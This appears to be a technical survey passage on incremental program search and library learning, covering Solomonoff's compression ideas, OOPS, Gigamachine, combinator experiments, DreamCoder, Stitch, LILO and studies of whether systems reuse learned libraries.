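The simplest compressor counts symbols. Under Laplace's rule, a symbol's probability is proportional to one plus the number of times it has occurred. Suppose a language has ten different symbols, and the solutions so far contain 90 symbols in total, of which 19 are x. Laplace's rule gives x a probability of 20/100 at every point in the next program.

Prediction by partial matching (PPM) also uses the symbols just before the one it predicts. Lisp writes x times x as (* x x). If x followed "* x" in eight of the nine places where that pair occurred, PPM might give x a probability of 0.8 there. The second x then takes about 0.3 bits to encode instead of 2.3, and searching for a program that contains this expression takes a quarter of the time.

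Savings like this multiply over a whole program. In Solomonoff's example from the first section, halving the length of a solution, a compression factor of two, cut the search from about 10^10 seconds to about 100. A factor of three would cut it to about a fifth of a second.

Solomonoff reports that a version of PPM compressed a 71-kilobyte Lisp file by a factor of 6.33. Much of this came from long function names, which the compressor had to encode letter by letter. A program search picks a whole name in one step, so it gains nothing from shorter spellings. Solomonoff guesses that without this gain the factor would be two, or perhaps three.

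Even this is probably optimistic for a new learner. Compressors do best on long files, and a system that has solved six small problems has a very short list. The factor is also an average over the whole file. Any part of the next solution that resembles nothing in the list takes at least as many bits to encode as before.

### Conceptual jump size

Solomonoff estimated search time as t/p, the time to test a solution divided by its probability, before he knew of Levin's proof that a search could achieve this time. He called this ratio the conceptual jump size, as Grace Solomonoff recounts in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*. A trainer who knows one solution to a problem can calculate t/p from the current guiding distribution, and the machine should need at most about twice that long. It may finish sooner if the trainer has missed an easier solution.

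The trainer can use this to put the problems in order. If the jump to a problem would take a year, the machine first needs an easier problem whose solution contains part of the harder one's. Solomonoff suggests working backwards from a hard problem. The trainer writes a function that solves it, splits that function into simpler ones, and keeps splitting until only the language's own operations remain. Each function becomes a problem, and the machine gets them in reverse order, simplest first. For example, the trainer would teach squares before fourth powers.

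Solomonoff worked mainly on elementary algebra, beginning with evaluating expressions and solving simple equations. Later lessons would cover calculus and English sentences about algebra. Eventually the system would become too complicated for anyone to calculate p, and the trainer would have to treat it like a human student, inferring what it had learned from which problems it solved quickly.

If the machine stops learning, either the jumps are too large or the update is failing to identify which functions are useful and when to use them. As a last resort, the trainer can program a missing function directly into the language, a step Solomonoff calls "Brain Surgery".

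In an abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff considered updating to be the harder part. He thought Moore's law had made training sequences much easier to write, since faster computers can make larger jumps. But doubling a computer's speed adds only one bit to the length of the programs it can find in a given time, and a thousandfold increase adds about ten. If the grammar offers twenty alternatives at each step, ten bits allow only about two more choices.

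In the same notes where Grace Solomonoff discusses the name, Alex Solomonoff asks how such a machine could learn anything its trainer doesn't know. He suggests running short searches on all available data and using any regularities they find as the training sequence. This would be very slow, and someone or something would still have to cut the data into pieces of a suitable size.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

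Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system (OOPS) that stores every successful program and never alters it. For each new task, OOPS spends half its search time on programs that begin with the most recent solution and extend it. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which must solve all the earlier tasks as well as the new one. Both kinds can call stored programs or edit copies of them.

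OOPS runs each program while still writing it. When execution reaches the end of the instructions written so far, OOPS adds another. The first few instructions can therefore change the probabilities that OOPS uses to search for the rest of the program.

If a solution takes t steps and has probability p given the stored programs, OOPS finds one within about 8t/p steps. The 8 is the product of three factors of two, which come from dividing the time between extended and fresh programs, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and restoring the computer's memory after each failed attempt.

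Schmidhuber gave OOPS a language similar to Forth, with 73 instructions, and two sets of 30 tasks. In the first set, task k was to print k ones followed by k twos. In the second, it was to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with k disks, which means moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^k − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program can generate them all by moving the top k − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the k − 1 disks on top of it.

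For the first five tasks, OOPS mostly extended the same program, which grew clumsier. On the sixth task, after about a third of a day on a personal computer, it found a recursive program of five instructions that works for every k. The remaining 24 tasks of this type then took about 20 milliseconds. About three days into the experiment, OOPS found a ten-instruction program for three disks that also works for any number of disks. All 60 tasks took about four days.

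The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probability of every instruction in the stored program for ones and twos. Both programs are recursive, so they share the instructions that set up a procedure and make it call itself. With this boost, the whole ten-instruction program has probability 9.3 × 10^(−11). Without it, the other seven instructions, which solve the puzzle, have probability 4.5 × 10^(−14), about 2,000 times smaller. Schmidhuber estimates that the boost made the search roughly 1,000 times faster and that it would otherwise have taken several years. Without the first set of tasks, OOPS had not got beyond three disks in a week.

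The boost lasts only while that program runs. OOPS carries over the stored programs, whereas Solomonoff's system also carries over the changed probabilities.

This is good evidence that an earlier solution can speed up a later search, but it is a single case. The five earlier tasks did not help the search for the general ones-and-twos program, and after each general program was found, the remaining tasks only required reusing it. Schmidhuber also prepared the language by hand. Before each set of tasks, he raised the probabilities of the instructions needed to reach that set's special operations. The instructions for recursion already included a test that stops at zero.

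The choice of language could have mattered more than the learning. Schmidhuber calculates that a language with only the seven instructions used in the Hanoi procedure would give that procedure a probability of 1.2 × 10^(−6), about 13,000 times the probability that OOPS reached by learning. But choosing that language would require knowing the solution, and the language would no longer be universal.

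OOPS also depends on a teacher to choose a good sequence of tasks. It does not generate easier tasks to prepare for a hard one, and solving a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the final task alone. Faster hardware would not remove the need for small steps. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the limits of physics, might take a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps, but that an additional 300 bits would be out of reach for centuries.

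### Gigamachine

Özkural's systems follow Solomonoff's plan more closely. *Stochastic Grammar Based Incremental Machine Learning Using Scheme* (Özkural and Aykanat) introduced the first, Gigamachine, as a step towards what Solomonoff called the Phase 1 machine, a general learner. Phase 2 would use that learner to solve optimisation problems, including how to improve its own guiding distribution. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes the first system more fully. That system predates the 2011 experiments.

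The reference language is Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, with nearly all of its standard library. A large library makes many operations short to express, but it also adds alternatives at each choice, which makes each alternative less likely. Özkural wanted a large search space to see what problems a realistic system would meet.

The grammar generates only programs with valid syntax. Many early candidates still failed because they used undefined variables, so Özkural added a record of the variables available at each point. The system gives the whole number n a probability proportional to 1/n², up to a fixed limit, so 10 is a hundred times less likely than 1.

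After each solution, Gigamachine changes the grammar in two ways. It moves the probability of each alternative one fifth of the way towards its frequency in the solutions so far. It also adds the new solution as a function that later programs can call, and gives it half of the probability reserved for calling earlier solutions. The 2011 system, Teramachine, also turns solutions into templates by leaving some of their parts blank, and adds any expression that occurs at least twice.

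Gigamachine needed 25,806 trials to find a program that squares a number. It then needed 25,056 to find one for fourth powers, which squares the square. The logical function nand ("not both") took 8.4 million trials, and nor ("neither"), which came after it, took 428,000. The share of candidate programs that caused errors fell from 97% during the search for squaring to 88% at the same stage of the last problem. The updates, which used only the form of the programs, had made meaningful programs more likely.

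The jump to factorials was too large for Gigamachine. It found a program that fitted the first four examples, 0! to 3!, but after more than a day it had not found one that also gave 4! = 24, and Özkural stopped the search. He concluded that both the search and the updates needed major improvements if he was to keep using Scheme. He was also working on a training sequence with recursive problems, since the current one had none before factorials.

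For the 2011 experiments, Özkural used 144 processor cores and ran the same sequence of problems with and without updates.

| Problem | Seconds without updates | Seconds with updates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 20.0 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Test whether a number is zero | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Fourth power | about 1,760 | 6.5 | 272 |
| Nand (not both) | 3,497 | 210 | 17 |
| Xor (exactly one) | 1,849 | 4.2 | 438 |
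| Whole sequence, including squaring | 7,150 | 245 | 29 |

The largest gains came where an earlier problem had supplied a useful part. Solving squaring first reduced the conceptual jump to fourth powers by a factor of about 2,100, equivalent to 11 bits. The solution for xor fell from 32.2 bits to 17.7 after nand had been solved. The solution for nand, which had no earlier logic problem to build on, became less than five bits shorter.

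The comparison is fair in that only the updates differ between the runs. But there are only six problems, and Özkural chose an order in which later ones build on earlier ones. In a sequence of three less closely related problems, the updates reduced the total time from 17 seconds to 10. He expected a mature system to learn from millions of small problems.

### Patterns that the updates miss

A compressor can speed up the search only if it detects what the solutions have in common. Özkural first tried the method in its original form, using a general-purpose compressor from the PAQ family to extend the list of solutions. Most of the programs it produced had invalid syntax. PAQ predicts bits, and it had too few examples to learn where Scheme requires a bracket. Generating programs from a grammar solves this problem, because the grammar already contains the syntax.

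However, Özkural's grammars are limited because they make each choice independently of the choices elsewhere in the program. Suppose a program can define an earlier solution with probability p1 and call it with probability p2. The definition and the call are useful only together, but the grammar chooses them independently, so most of the calls it generates refer to functions that the program has not defined. Özkural had to add a mechanism to keep track of definitions.

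Adjusting the probabilities can also store only a limited amount of information, because a grammar with a fixed set of rules has a fixed number of probabilities. To store more, the system needs new rules. But Özkural's method of finding common expressions compares only their written form, so it would count (+ x x) and (* 2 x) as different even though they compute the same thing.

PPM predicts the next symbol from the program so far, so for a given partial program it makes the same prediction whatever the problem. Solomonoff pointed out that the best next symbol also depends on the problem. If the examples show outputs that grow very quickly, multiplication is a better guess than subtraction. He wanted a guiding distribution that could be any computable function of both the problem and the program so far, and noted that few prediction systems allow this. He also considered merging the guiding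 distributions of machines with different training. The merged system can use what either machine has learned, but simple merging doesn't combine a function from one with a function from the other.

### When stored solutions slow the search

Earlier solutions help only if the search can find the right one. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely solutions takes about ten bits, which makes the search about 1,000 times longer than if the right one were already known. Schmidhuber expects useful code to become harder to find and edit as OOPS stores more programs. He thinks much of the content of later programs will be about how to use the earlier ones.

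Gigamachine gives more probability to recent solutions, which works well if the next problem resembles the last. It assigns half of the probability to the newest solution and halves the share of every older one. A solution that takes one bit to select when it is new takes 11 bits ten problems later, unless something restores its share. In Teramachine, a solution can regain probability when later programs use it.

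Updating also makes programs that use neglected parts of the language harder to find. In Teramachine, an alternative that no solution has used loses one eighth of its probability at each update. After 100 updates it has about 1/600,000 of its original probability, so a program that needs it even once takes about 600,000 times longer to find. Under Laplace's rule the probability falls more slowly. If there are ten alternatives and the solutions contain 1,000 choices among them, an unused one still has a probability of 1/1,010, about a hundredth of its original value. In both cases the implicit reference machine stays universal, but the constant in the invariance theorem can grow with every update.

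Schmidhuber criticised one of his earlier methods, adaptive Levin search, for a similar reason. It raised the probability of each successful program by a fixed learning rate and lowered the probabilities of the others to compensate, so learning from one problem could slow down the next. When OOPS stores a new solution, it does not lower the probability of programs that already worked. In exchange, it spends time trying to extend the latest solution, which at most doubles the search time.

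Stored solutions can also make each trial slower. If every candidate begins with the definitions of all earlier solutions, the computer has to reread them each time. Teramachine avoids most of this by including only the definitions that a candidate selects. Dividing the times for nand by the number of trials still gives about 8.2 microseconds per trial with updates and 5.4 without, so the updates reduced the number of trials by a factor of 25 but the running time by a factor of only 17. The stored definitions may be part of the reason trials were slower, although longer candidate programs could have the same effect.

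Özkural's later design (in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014) adds a test for whether to keep a new rule. Its grammar can make a choice depend on the neighbouring symbols, and the system stores several solutions for each problem. When a series of choices recurs in these solutions, the system proposes a rule that makes them all in one step. It keeps the rule only if adding it increases the probability of the grammar multiplied by the probability the grammar gives to all the stored solutions.

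Measured in bits, a rule passes the test if it shortens the two-part description of the solutions, where the grammar is the model. If a rule takes 30 bits to state and saves four bits each time a solution uses it, the savings exceed those 30 bits at the eighth use. The system recalculates the probabilities of all the solutions, so the test also includes the bits that the new rule adds to solutions that don't use it. Özkural leaves experiments with this design to future work.

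## Changing the primitive operations: combinators and learned libraries

A system can also update its reference machine by changing the primitives, the built-in operations that each take one symbol to write. In 2013, Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov proposed that the machine should be updatable, so that solving one task makes later ones easier. They argued that universal induction becomes practical only when the machine suits its environment. To test the idea, they chose combinatory logic because it is a universal language whose primitives are easy to add and remove.

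### Combinatory logic

Some of Tromp's interpreters are based on combinatory logic. A program in this notation is a row of combinators, which are symbols that copy, move or drop the expressions after them.

| Combinator | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| S | Sxyz → xz(yz) | Gives z to both x and y |
| K | Kxy → x | Drops y |
| I | Ix → x | Changes nothing |
| B | Bxyz → x(yz) | Groups y with z |
| C | Cxyz → xzy | Swaps y and z |
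| W | Wxy → xyy | Copies y |
| Y | Yx → x(Yx) | Repeats x forever |

Here x, y and z stand for any expressions. Symbols group from the left, so xyz means (xy)z unless brackets show otherwise. To run a program, the machine keeps applying the rule for the leftmost combinator until a 0 or a 1 comes to the front. The digits have no rules, so the machine leaves that digit in place and continues with what follows. The output is the resulting row of digits, without the brackets.

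For example, the program SWW(B0) runs as follows.

1. The S rule takes W, W and B0 as its x, y and z, which gives W(B0)(W(B0)).
2. The W rule copies the second expression, which gives B0(W(B0))(W(B0)).
3. The B rule groups the last two expressions, which gives 0(W(B0)(W(B0))).

The brackets after the 0 now hold the expression from step 1. Steps 2 and 3 therefore repeat forever, and each round adds a 0, as in 0(0(W(B0)(W(B0)))), so the output is an endless string of zeros. Any other expression can replace the 0. For example, SWW(B(01)) prints 010101 and so on. The pattern SWW(Bx) does the same job as Yx.

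S and K alone are universal, because every other combinator abbreviates some expression made from them. B is short for S(KS)K, and W is short for SS(SK). Each set of combinators that includes S and K can therefore serve as a different reference machine. The program SWW(B0) produces endless zeros and has 14 symbols when its abbreviations are written out, but SSS(SSS)(S(K0)) produces the same output with nine. The nine-symbol program takes six steps to reach its first 0, while SWW(B0) takes three.

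### What a larger set costs

If all symbols are equally likely, a set of four needs two bits per symbol and a set of eight needs three. The lengths below exclude brackets.

| Program for endless zeros | Symbols in the set | Length in symbols | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS(SSS)(S(K0)) | S, K, 0, 1 | 9 | 18 |
| SWW(B0) | S, K, I, C, B, W, 0, 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Y0 | S, K, Y, 0, 1 | 2 | 4.6 |
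| Y0 | S, K, I, C, B, W, Y, 0, 1 | 2 | 6.3 |

Moving from four symbols to eight saves three bits on this task, which would make a Levin search about eight times faster if the running times were similar. A complete code must also record the brackets. Tromp does this with one extra bit for each symbol and one for each function application, which brings the totals to 35 bits with four symbols and 24 with eight, a difference of 11 bits.

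However, moving from two bits to three makes every symbol 50% longer, so a program becomes shorter only if the larger set removes more than a third of its symbols. The digits 0 and 1 also get longer, and the new combinators don't replace them. For example, 45 patternless digits take 90 bits with the smaller set and 135 with the larger one.

The programs in these experiments are about 5 to 50 bits long, far shorter than any interpreter in Tromp's table, so adding or removing a single primitive can change which program is shortest.

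### Breeding programs

Potapov and Rodionov used a genetic algorithm to search for programs. The algorithm starts with random expressions, selects those that do best, and exchanges parts between them to produce new ones. Combinators suit this method because they have no variables, so a part cut from one program still makes sense in another.

The population had 2,000 members and usually converged within 500 generations. The researchers ran the search many times on each task to see how often it reached the best solution. They looked for the shortest program that prints a given string rather than mixing the predictions of many programs, although they expected mixing to give similar results.

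The first target was a short run of zeros. With S, K, 0 and 1, the search reliably found programs such as S00(S00(000)). The S rule turns S00x into 0x(0x), so n zeros become 2n + 2. Three zeros become 8 and then 18, and the program stops. This program has nine symbols, the same as the endless program, so there is no reason to prefer the endless one when the target is short. That is a problem for prediction, because a program that stops where the data stop can't forecast what comes next.

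For a target of 28 zeros, the search found programs of ten to twelve symbols that printed at most two extra zeros. A program that prints zeros forever was shorter, but the search did not find it. It found such endless programs only for much longer targets, such as 80 zeros, and then in only about 27% of runs. With I, C, B and W added, the search found the endless program SWW(B0) or an equivalent on every run, within a few tens of generations, even for a short target.

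### Patterns that repeat

For the alternating string 0101…, the larger set led reliably to SWW(B(01)) in 50 to 100 generations. With Y available, the answer simplifies to Y(01). The search found it in one or two generations when the set was S, K, Y, 0 and 1, and took at least twice as long when I, C, B and W were also included. The four extra combinators were useless for this task, but the search still spent time trying them.

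When the repeated block was 0111, alternatives to the obvious SWW(B(0111)) also appeared in more than 90% of cases. One was SWW(B(W011)), which works because W011 turns into 0111. It is the same length but doesn't contain the block itself. Potapov and Rodionov suggest that a system may therefore learn useful expressions more easily from simple tasks. The common pattern SWW(Bx) is easy to see in the solutions for 0 and 01, while harder tasks have many equivalent solutions that look different.

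A harder target consisted of a random-looking string of 25 bits followed by its first 20 bits again, so the natural continuation is the missing 11010. With S, K, 0 and 1, the search always found an exact solution and usually predicted this continuation. One of the solutions was

S00(S10(011001(S101)0)).

The innermost part, S101, becomes 1101, so the brackets around it contain the block z = 01100111010. Then S10z prints 1z0z, and S00 prints 01z0z twice, giving two copies of the 25 bits. The program takes 17 symbols, or 34 bits, compared with 90 bits for writing out the target. Part of the saving is coincidental, because the 11-bit block z occurs twice within the supposedly random string.

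The program stops after two copies. Making S and K repeat the string forever would take six more symbols, or 12 bits, and two copies are too little data to justify the added length. Potapov and Rodionov tried adding another copy to the target, but solutions that repeat endlessly remained very hard to find.

### When more primitives made things worse

On the same target, the set with I, C, B and W produced exact solutions with a suitable continuation in only about 60% of runs. Potapov and Rodionov noted that these solutions were less complex than the earlier ones, so they attributed the result to the search. Their example has 16 symbols instead of 17, but at three bits per symbol instead of two, it takes 48 bits instead of 34. This makes it about 16,000 times less probable on its own machine than the earlier solution was on its machine. Eleven of the 16 symbols are digits, each of which now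 takes an extra bit. The larger set therefore made the prior worse for this task as well as making the search harder.

Adding only Y to S and K gave even worse results. The population quickly filled with simple but wrong programs such as Y(S0011), which prints 01011 repeatedly and matches only the first six bits of the target. The researchers call Y an "anti-heuristic" in this case. With Y, a few symbols can produce an endless pattern that fits the start of the data, and such programs probably displaced the longer expressions that could have led to an exact solution.

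The main problem this time was the genetic search, not the prior. The search didn't find the program Y(0(S10(011001(S101)0))), which repeats the 25-bit string forever and makes the right prediction. The program has 16 symbols, which take about 37 bits with this set, only three bits more than the best solution from S and K.

Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that much simpler methods can find repetition. The reason to search for programs is that they can also express patterns nobody designed the system to look for. The last target tested this with ones separated by growing gaps, as in 01 001 0001 00001. The search found an exact solution in fewer than 20% of runs, and these solutions did not continue the pattern correctly. One solution continued with 0001, although the next gap should have been longer than all the earlier ones. The researchers point out that a weighted mixture of programs can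 predict well even if the shortest program continues incorrectly, but they still found the result far from ideal.

Potapov and Rodionov also compared the genetic search with trying every expression in turn. The genetic search solved some tasks that the exhaustive search could not finish in a reasonable time, and the reverse never happened. Extra combinators had less clear effects on the exhaustive search. A set of primitives can thus suit one search method but not another, and they conclude that the choice of primitives should depend on both the task and the search method.

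In all these experiments, researchers chose the library by hand. They took the sets of primitives from the standard combinators of mathematical logic and noticed the useful patterns in the solutions themselves. The experiments show how much changing the primitives can help or harm a search, but no machine changed its own primitives between tasks. The researchers left automatic updating for later work.

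### When a new primitive pays for itself

Özkural's test for new grammar rules also works for primitives: a new one is worth adding if it shortens the total description of the solutions. Suppose the solutions so far contain n symbols in total, in a language with a equally likely symbols, and an expression of s symbols occurs m times. As a primitive, the expression takes one symbol each time instead of s, which saves m(s − 1) symbols. Its definition adds s symbols, and every symbol now costs log2(a + 1) bits instead of log2 a. The new primitive therefore shortens the total if

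(n − m(s − 1) + s) log2(a + 1) < n log2 a.

In a language with four primitives, solutions totalling 100 symbols take 200 bits. If a five-symbol expression occurs four times in them, making it a primitive removes 11 symbols overall but raises the total to 207 bits, because each symbol takes more bits when there are five primitives. If the expression occurs five times, making it a primitive lowers the total to 197 bits.

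In a language with 100 primitives, adding one more barely lengthens the codes for the others, and two uses are enough to justify adding it. But these small increases add up. If a system adds another 100 primitives that its next solution doesn't need, each symbol takes one more bit to encode, and a 20-symbol solution takes about a million times as long to find. A guiding distribution can reduce this slowdown by giving rarely used primitives longer codes.

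### DreamCoder

The best-known system that builds its own library comes from Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*. Given a set of tasks, DreamCoder looks for a library D and a solution ρ_x for each task x that together minimise

−log2 P(D) − Σ log2 P(ρ_x | D).

The first term is the library's length in bits, and the second is the total length of the solutions written with it. The system can't minimise both at once, so it repeats three phases.

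1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, and keeps up to five for each task.
2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites these programs to reveal what they have in common, and adds the expressions that shorten the total most.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network to predict which programs will solve a given task. Half of the training examples are tasks it has already solved, and the other half come from random programs written with the new library.

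Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of search as roughly the number of plausible choices at each step raised to the power of the program's length. The library shortens the program, and the neural network uses the task to rule out most of the extra choices.

The rewriting in the second phase finds shared structure that Özkural's method could miss, because that method compared only the written form of expressions. For example, DreamCoder solved one task by doubling every number in a list and another by subtracting one from every number. The two programs looked different, but after rewriting they shared a function, which programmers call "map", that applies any operation to each item of a list. The programs could be rewritten in about 10^14 ways within the limits the researchers set, and a compact data structure allowed DreamCoder to compare the rewritten versions in minutes.

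Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within ten minutes each. After learning from 128 other problems, it solved 79.6%. In another set of tasks, it learned to sort a list with five function calls. The same program requires 32 calls in the starting language, and finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years. DreamCoder also did better than versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them, so the gain didn't come only from remembering answers.

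Most of these experiments started with primitives that people had chosen, including map. In one test, however, DreamCoder started with only a few basic operations from the Lisp of 1959 and the Y combinator. The Y combinator, which had ruined one of Potapov and Rodionov's searches, was its only source of recursion. After about five days on 64 processors, DreamCoder had solved all 20 programming tasks and had built map and other standard list functions.

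### Finding shared expressions faster

DreamCoder's rewriting was too slow for large collections of programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, replaced it with a tool called Stitch, which searches directly for the expression that would save the most. In a simplified version of their example, three programs contain the expressions

3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)).

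All three have a part of the form 3 + α × β, which can become a new function of α and β. In a simple symbol count, each use of the function saves two symbols and its definition takes five, so three uses save one overall. Stitch measures program size and doesn't count how much adding the function lengthens the codes of the other symbols. That extra length would cancel such a small saving.

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in step by step. A partial pattern such as "3 + something" matches some parts of the programs, and filling in more detail cannot add matches. The total size of the matching parts therefore limits what any completed version could save. If that limit is below the best saving found so far, Stitch drops the pattern and every pattern that could be built from it. This made Stitch between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, and it used about a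 hundredth of the memory.

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing just one best function to add is NP-complete, even when every program is a flat list of symbols. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and there probably isn't one.

### Libraries for language models

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combined Stitch with a language model that writes candidate programs. The language model solved 76% of text-editing tasks by itself, but only 53% when given Stitch's new functions, which had names like "fn_42". When a language model wrote a readable name and description for each function, the figure rose to 63%. For a system that reads its library as text, how much a primitive helps also depends on how easy it is to understand.

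The full system, which added an exhaustive search, solved 77% of these tasks, about the same as a language model with the same search and no library. On drawing tasks, the full system solved 49% and the language model with search solved 38%, but the three runs varied widely.

Grand and colleagues separately tested the libraries without help from a language model. They froze each library and ran the same search with the same time limit. The search solved 22% of the text-editing tasks and 1% of the drawing tasks with the original primitives, compared with 64% and 41% with LILO's library. Only the library changed, so this is good evidence that changing the primitives can help by itself.

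In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) moved from small languages to ordinary Python. They measured the length of a library and its programs by the probability a language model assigns to their text, so the model replaces the reference machine. Their method, Librarian, rewrote solutions to programming-contest problems and reduced the total length by 47%. The library functions were used about five times each on average, although 38% were used only once.

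They also asked coding agents from early 2025 to extract a shared library from several software projects. The combined code usually grew, in one case to nine times its original length. Sometimes an agent wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same code again instead of using it.

### Do systems reuse what they learn?

A system can improve after gaining a library that it never uses. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for reuse in two systems. LEGO-Prover writes computer-checked proofs and stores lemmas, small theorems that help to prove larger ones. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which stores Python functions for mathematics problems, reused its functions successfully three times in 3,201 questions. It did better on most of the subjects tested when the researchers switched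 reuse off.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, found that each attempt by LEGO-Prover used about 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler system without a library. In one comparison, LEGO-Prover solved 29% of the problems and the simpler system 23% when both had the same number of attempts, but LEGO-Prover's figure fell to 24% when both had the same amount of computing. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) likewise attributes TroVE's advantage to extra computing. The choice of problems may partly explain the TroVE result. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they had in common.

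Two systems from 2026 give much better evidence of reuse. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also stores lemmas for computer-checked proofs, but it groups similar lemmas, replaces each group with more general ones, and deletes lemmas it rarely uses. On new problems in three areas of mathematics, 71% of the successful proofs used a lemma from the library. DreamProver also needed about half as many output tokens (pieces of text a model writes) per problem as a leading system without such a library, so extra computing during the test doesn't explain its better results. This count excludes the tokens used to build the library.

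In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library for proving that software is correct. It contains functions and theorems about them, both generalised by the system from solutions to 3,835 earlier tasks. The library raised the average success rate of three language models from 63% to 73% under the same time limit, and additional libraries for each type of test raised it to 78.5%. With both kinds of library, 173 of the 661 successful solutions contained the name of a library theorem and 117 contained the name of a library function. These counts are minimums because some uses leave no name in the text.

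In both projects, a badly organised library was worse than none.

| Version | DreamProver: inequalities proved, out of 154 | VeriBase: programming problems solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 55 | 69 |
| Large library without proper consolidation | 53 | 65 |
| Full system | 104 | 85 |

The unconsolidated VeriBase library had about 17,000 entries, almost three times as many as the full system's. The language models had to find the useful entries among many that were redundant or too specific. Potapov and Rodionov's search had a similar problem when they gave it unnecessary combinators.

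### Compressing the past or the future

All these systems choose functions by how much they would have saved on earlier tasks, which works badly if the tasks change. Hernandez Cano and colleagues studied this problem with 60 people, who built patterns on a grid and could store any intermediate pattern for later use. In one experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one. Compressing past solutions was then close to the best strategy, and people did about equally well.

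In the other experiment, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, and no pattern in a group was a useful step towards the others. The components that people saved most often would have shortened the whole series, including patterns still to come, more than those chosen by the compression method or a language model. The researchers conclude that people try to anticipate what they will need.

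The comparison favours people somewhat, because it pools the most common choices of 30 participants, which removes many individual mistakes. The researchers have not yet built a program that anticipates tasks in this way. The exact update of a reference machine would anticipate them automatically, because it also assigns weight to hypotheses about how the tasks change.

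## Learning one representation for many data sets

A library gives a learner new building blocks for its programs. A learner can also put what a group of data strings has in common into one program, which then needs only a short input to print each string. Potapov and Rodionov (2012), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, call such a program a representation. Their main example is computer vision, where a method describes each image separately but makes the same assumptions about all of them.

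### Counting the shared part once

Let S be a program for U, and let S(y) be what U prints when it runs S with the input y. S is a representation of the strings x_1, …, x_n if each of them has an input y_i, its model, such that S(y_i) = x_i. According to the representational minimum description length principle, the best representation is the one that minimises

l(S) + l(y_1) + … + l(y_n),

where l is length in bits and y_i is the shortest input that prints x_i. DreamCoder's criterion has the same form, with a library in place of S.

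Suppose the data are sixteen strings of eight bits, each made of a four-bit block printed twice, such as 00010001. Written out, they take 128 bits. If a program that prints its input twice takes 15 bits, the total falls to 15 + 16 × 4 = 79 bits. Another program could store all sixteen strings and print the one whose number it receives. Its inputs also take four bits each, but the program alone takes more than 128 bits, so the total is longer than if the strings were written out. The doubling program shortens the total only if there are at least four strings. With three, the total is 27 bits instead of 24.

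The minimum approximates K_U(x_1…x_n), the complexity of the whole collection. A program that contains S and all the models can print all the strings, so the complexity is at most the total above, plus a few bits to run S repeatedly and to mark where each model ends. If S captures everything the strings share and contains nothing superfluous, the total is close to the complexity. Describing ten strings separately would repeat the part they share, which would add about 9,000 bits if S is 1,000 bits long.

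Once a learner has S, the complexity of a new string x is the length of the shortest y with S(y) = x. Potapov and Rodionov write this as K_S(x), with S in place of the reference machine. Unlike U, S doesn't have to be universal. The doubling program can't print 0001, but this doesn't matter as long as all the data are doubled. A learner can use one representation for images and another for sound, and can replace either during its lifetime, because U can still run the new one.

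Changing U also matters less for a collection of strings than for a single string. If u is V's interpreter for U, then uS is a representation on V that accepts the same models. The collection's total description length includes the interpreter only once, so a 1,000-bit interpreter adds an average of one bit per string to a collection of 1,000 strings.

### Searching for the models separately

Splitting the data also makes the search much shorter. Suppose S takes 10 bits and each of ten strings has an 8-bit model. A single program that prints the whole collection would then take 10 + 10 × 8 = 90 bits, so a search for it would have to cover about 2^90, or 1.2 × 10^27, candidates. At a microsecond each, this would take about 39 trillion years.

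If the search handles the strings one at a time, it tries 2^8 models for each of the ten strings, and does this for each of the 2^10 possible representations:

2^10 × 10 × 2^8 = 2,621,440 candidates, or less than three seconds.

The joint search takes so long because it can't confirm the right model for the first string until it has also found the right models for the other nine.

Both figures leave out running times, and splitting doesn't shorten the search for S itself. An 8-bit model is easy to find by trying every input, but the model of a photograph may take thousands of bits, which is too many for this kind of search. Practical vision programs instead calculate edges or other features directly from the pixels.

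Features alone are not enough for universal induction, though. Potapov and Rodionov (2014), in *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization*, point out that we can measure the length of a list of features without knowing how much of the image it leaves out. If a program S rebuilds the data exactly, we know that nothing is missing. They therefore wanted both a program S that turns models into data and a fast program S' that turns data into models.

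### Specialising the search

Their idea comes from partial evaluation, a technique for speeding up a program when one of its inputs is already known. A program that raises x to the power n has to work for every n, so it multiplies by x in a loop and counts the rounds. If n is always 2, we can replace this program with one that calculates x × x, with no loop and no counting. The new program takes only x as input and gives the same answers as the old one for n = 2.

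The program to speed up here is the model search, which takes two inputs, S and x. We can write it as M(S, x).

1. M(S, x) tries inputs to S until it finds the shortest y that prints x. Its result is therefore a model of x, so S(M(S, x)) = x.
2. Keep S fixed and specialise M for it. The result is a program S' with one input, and S'(x) = M(S, x).
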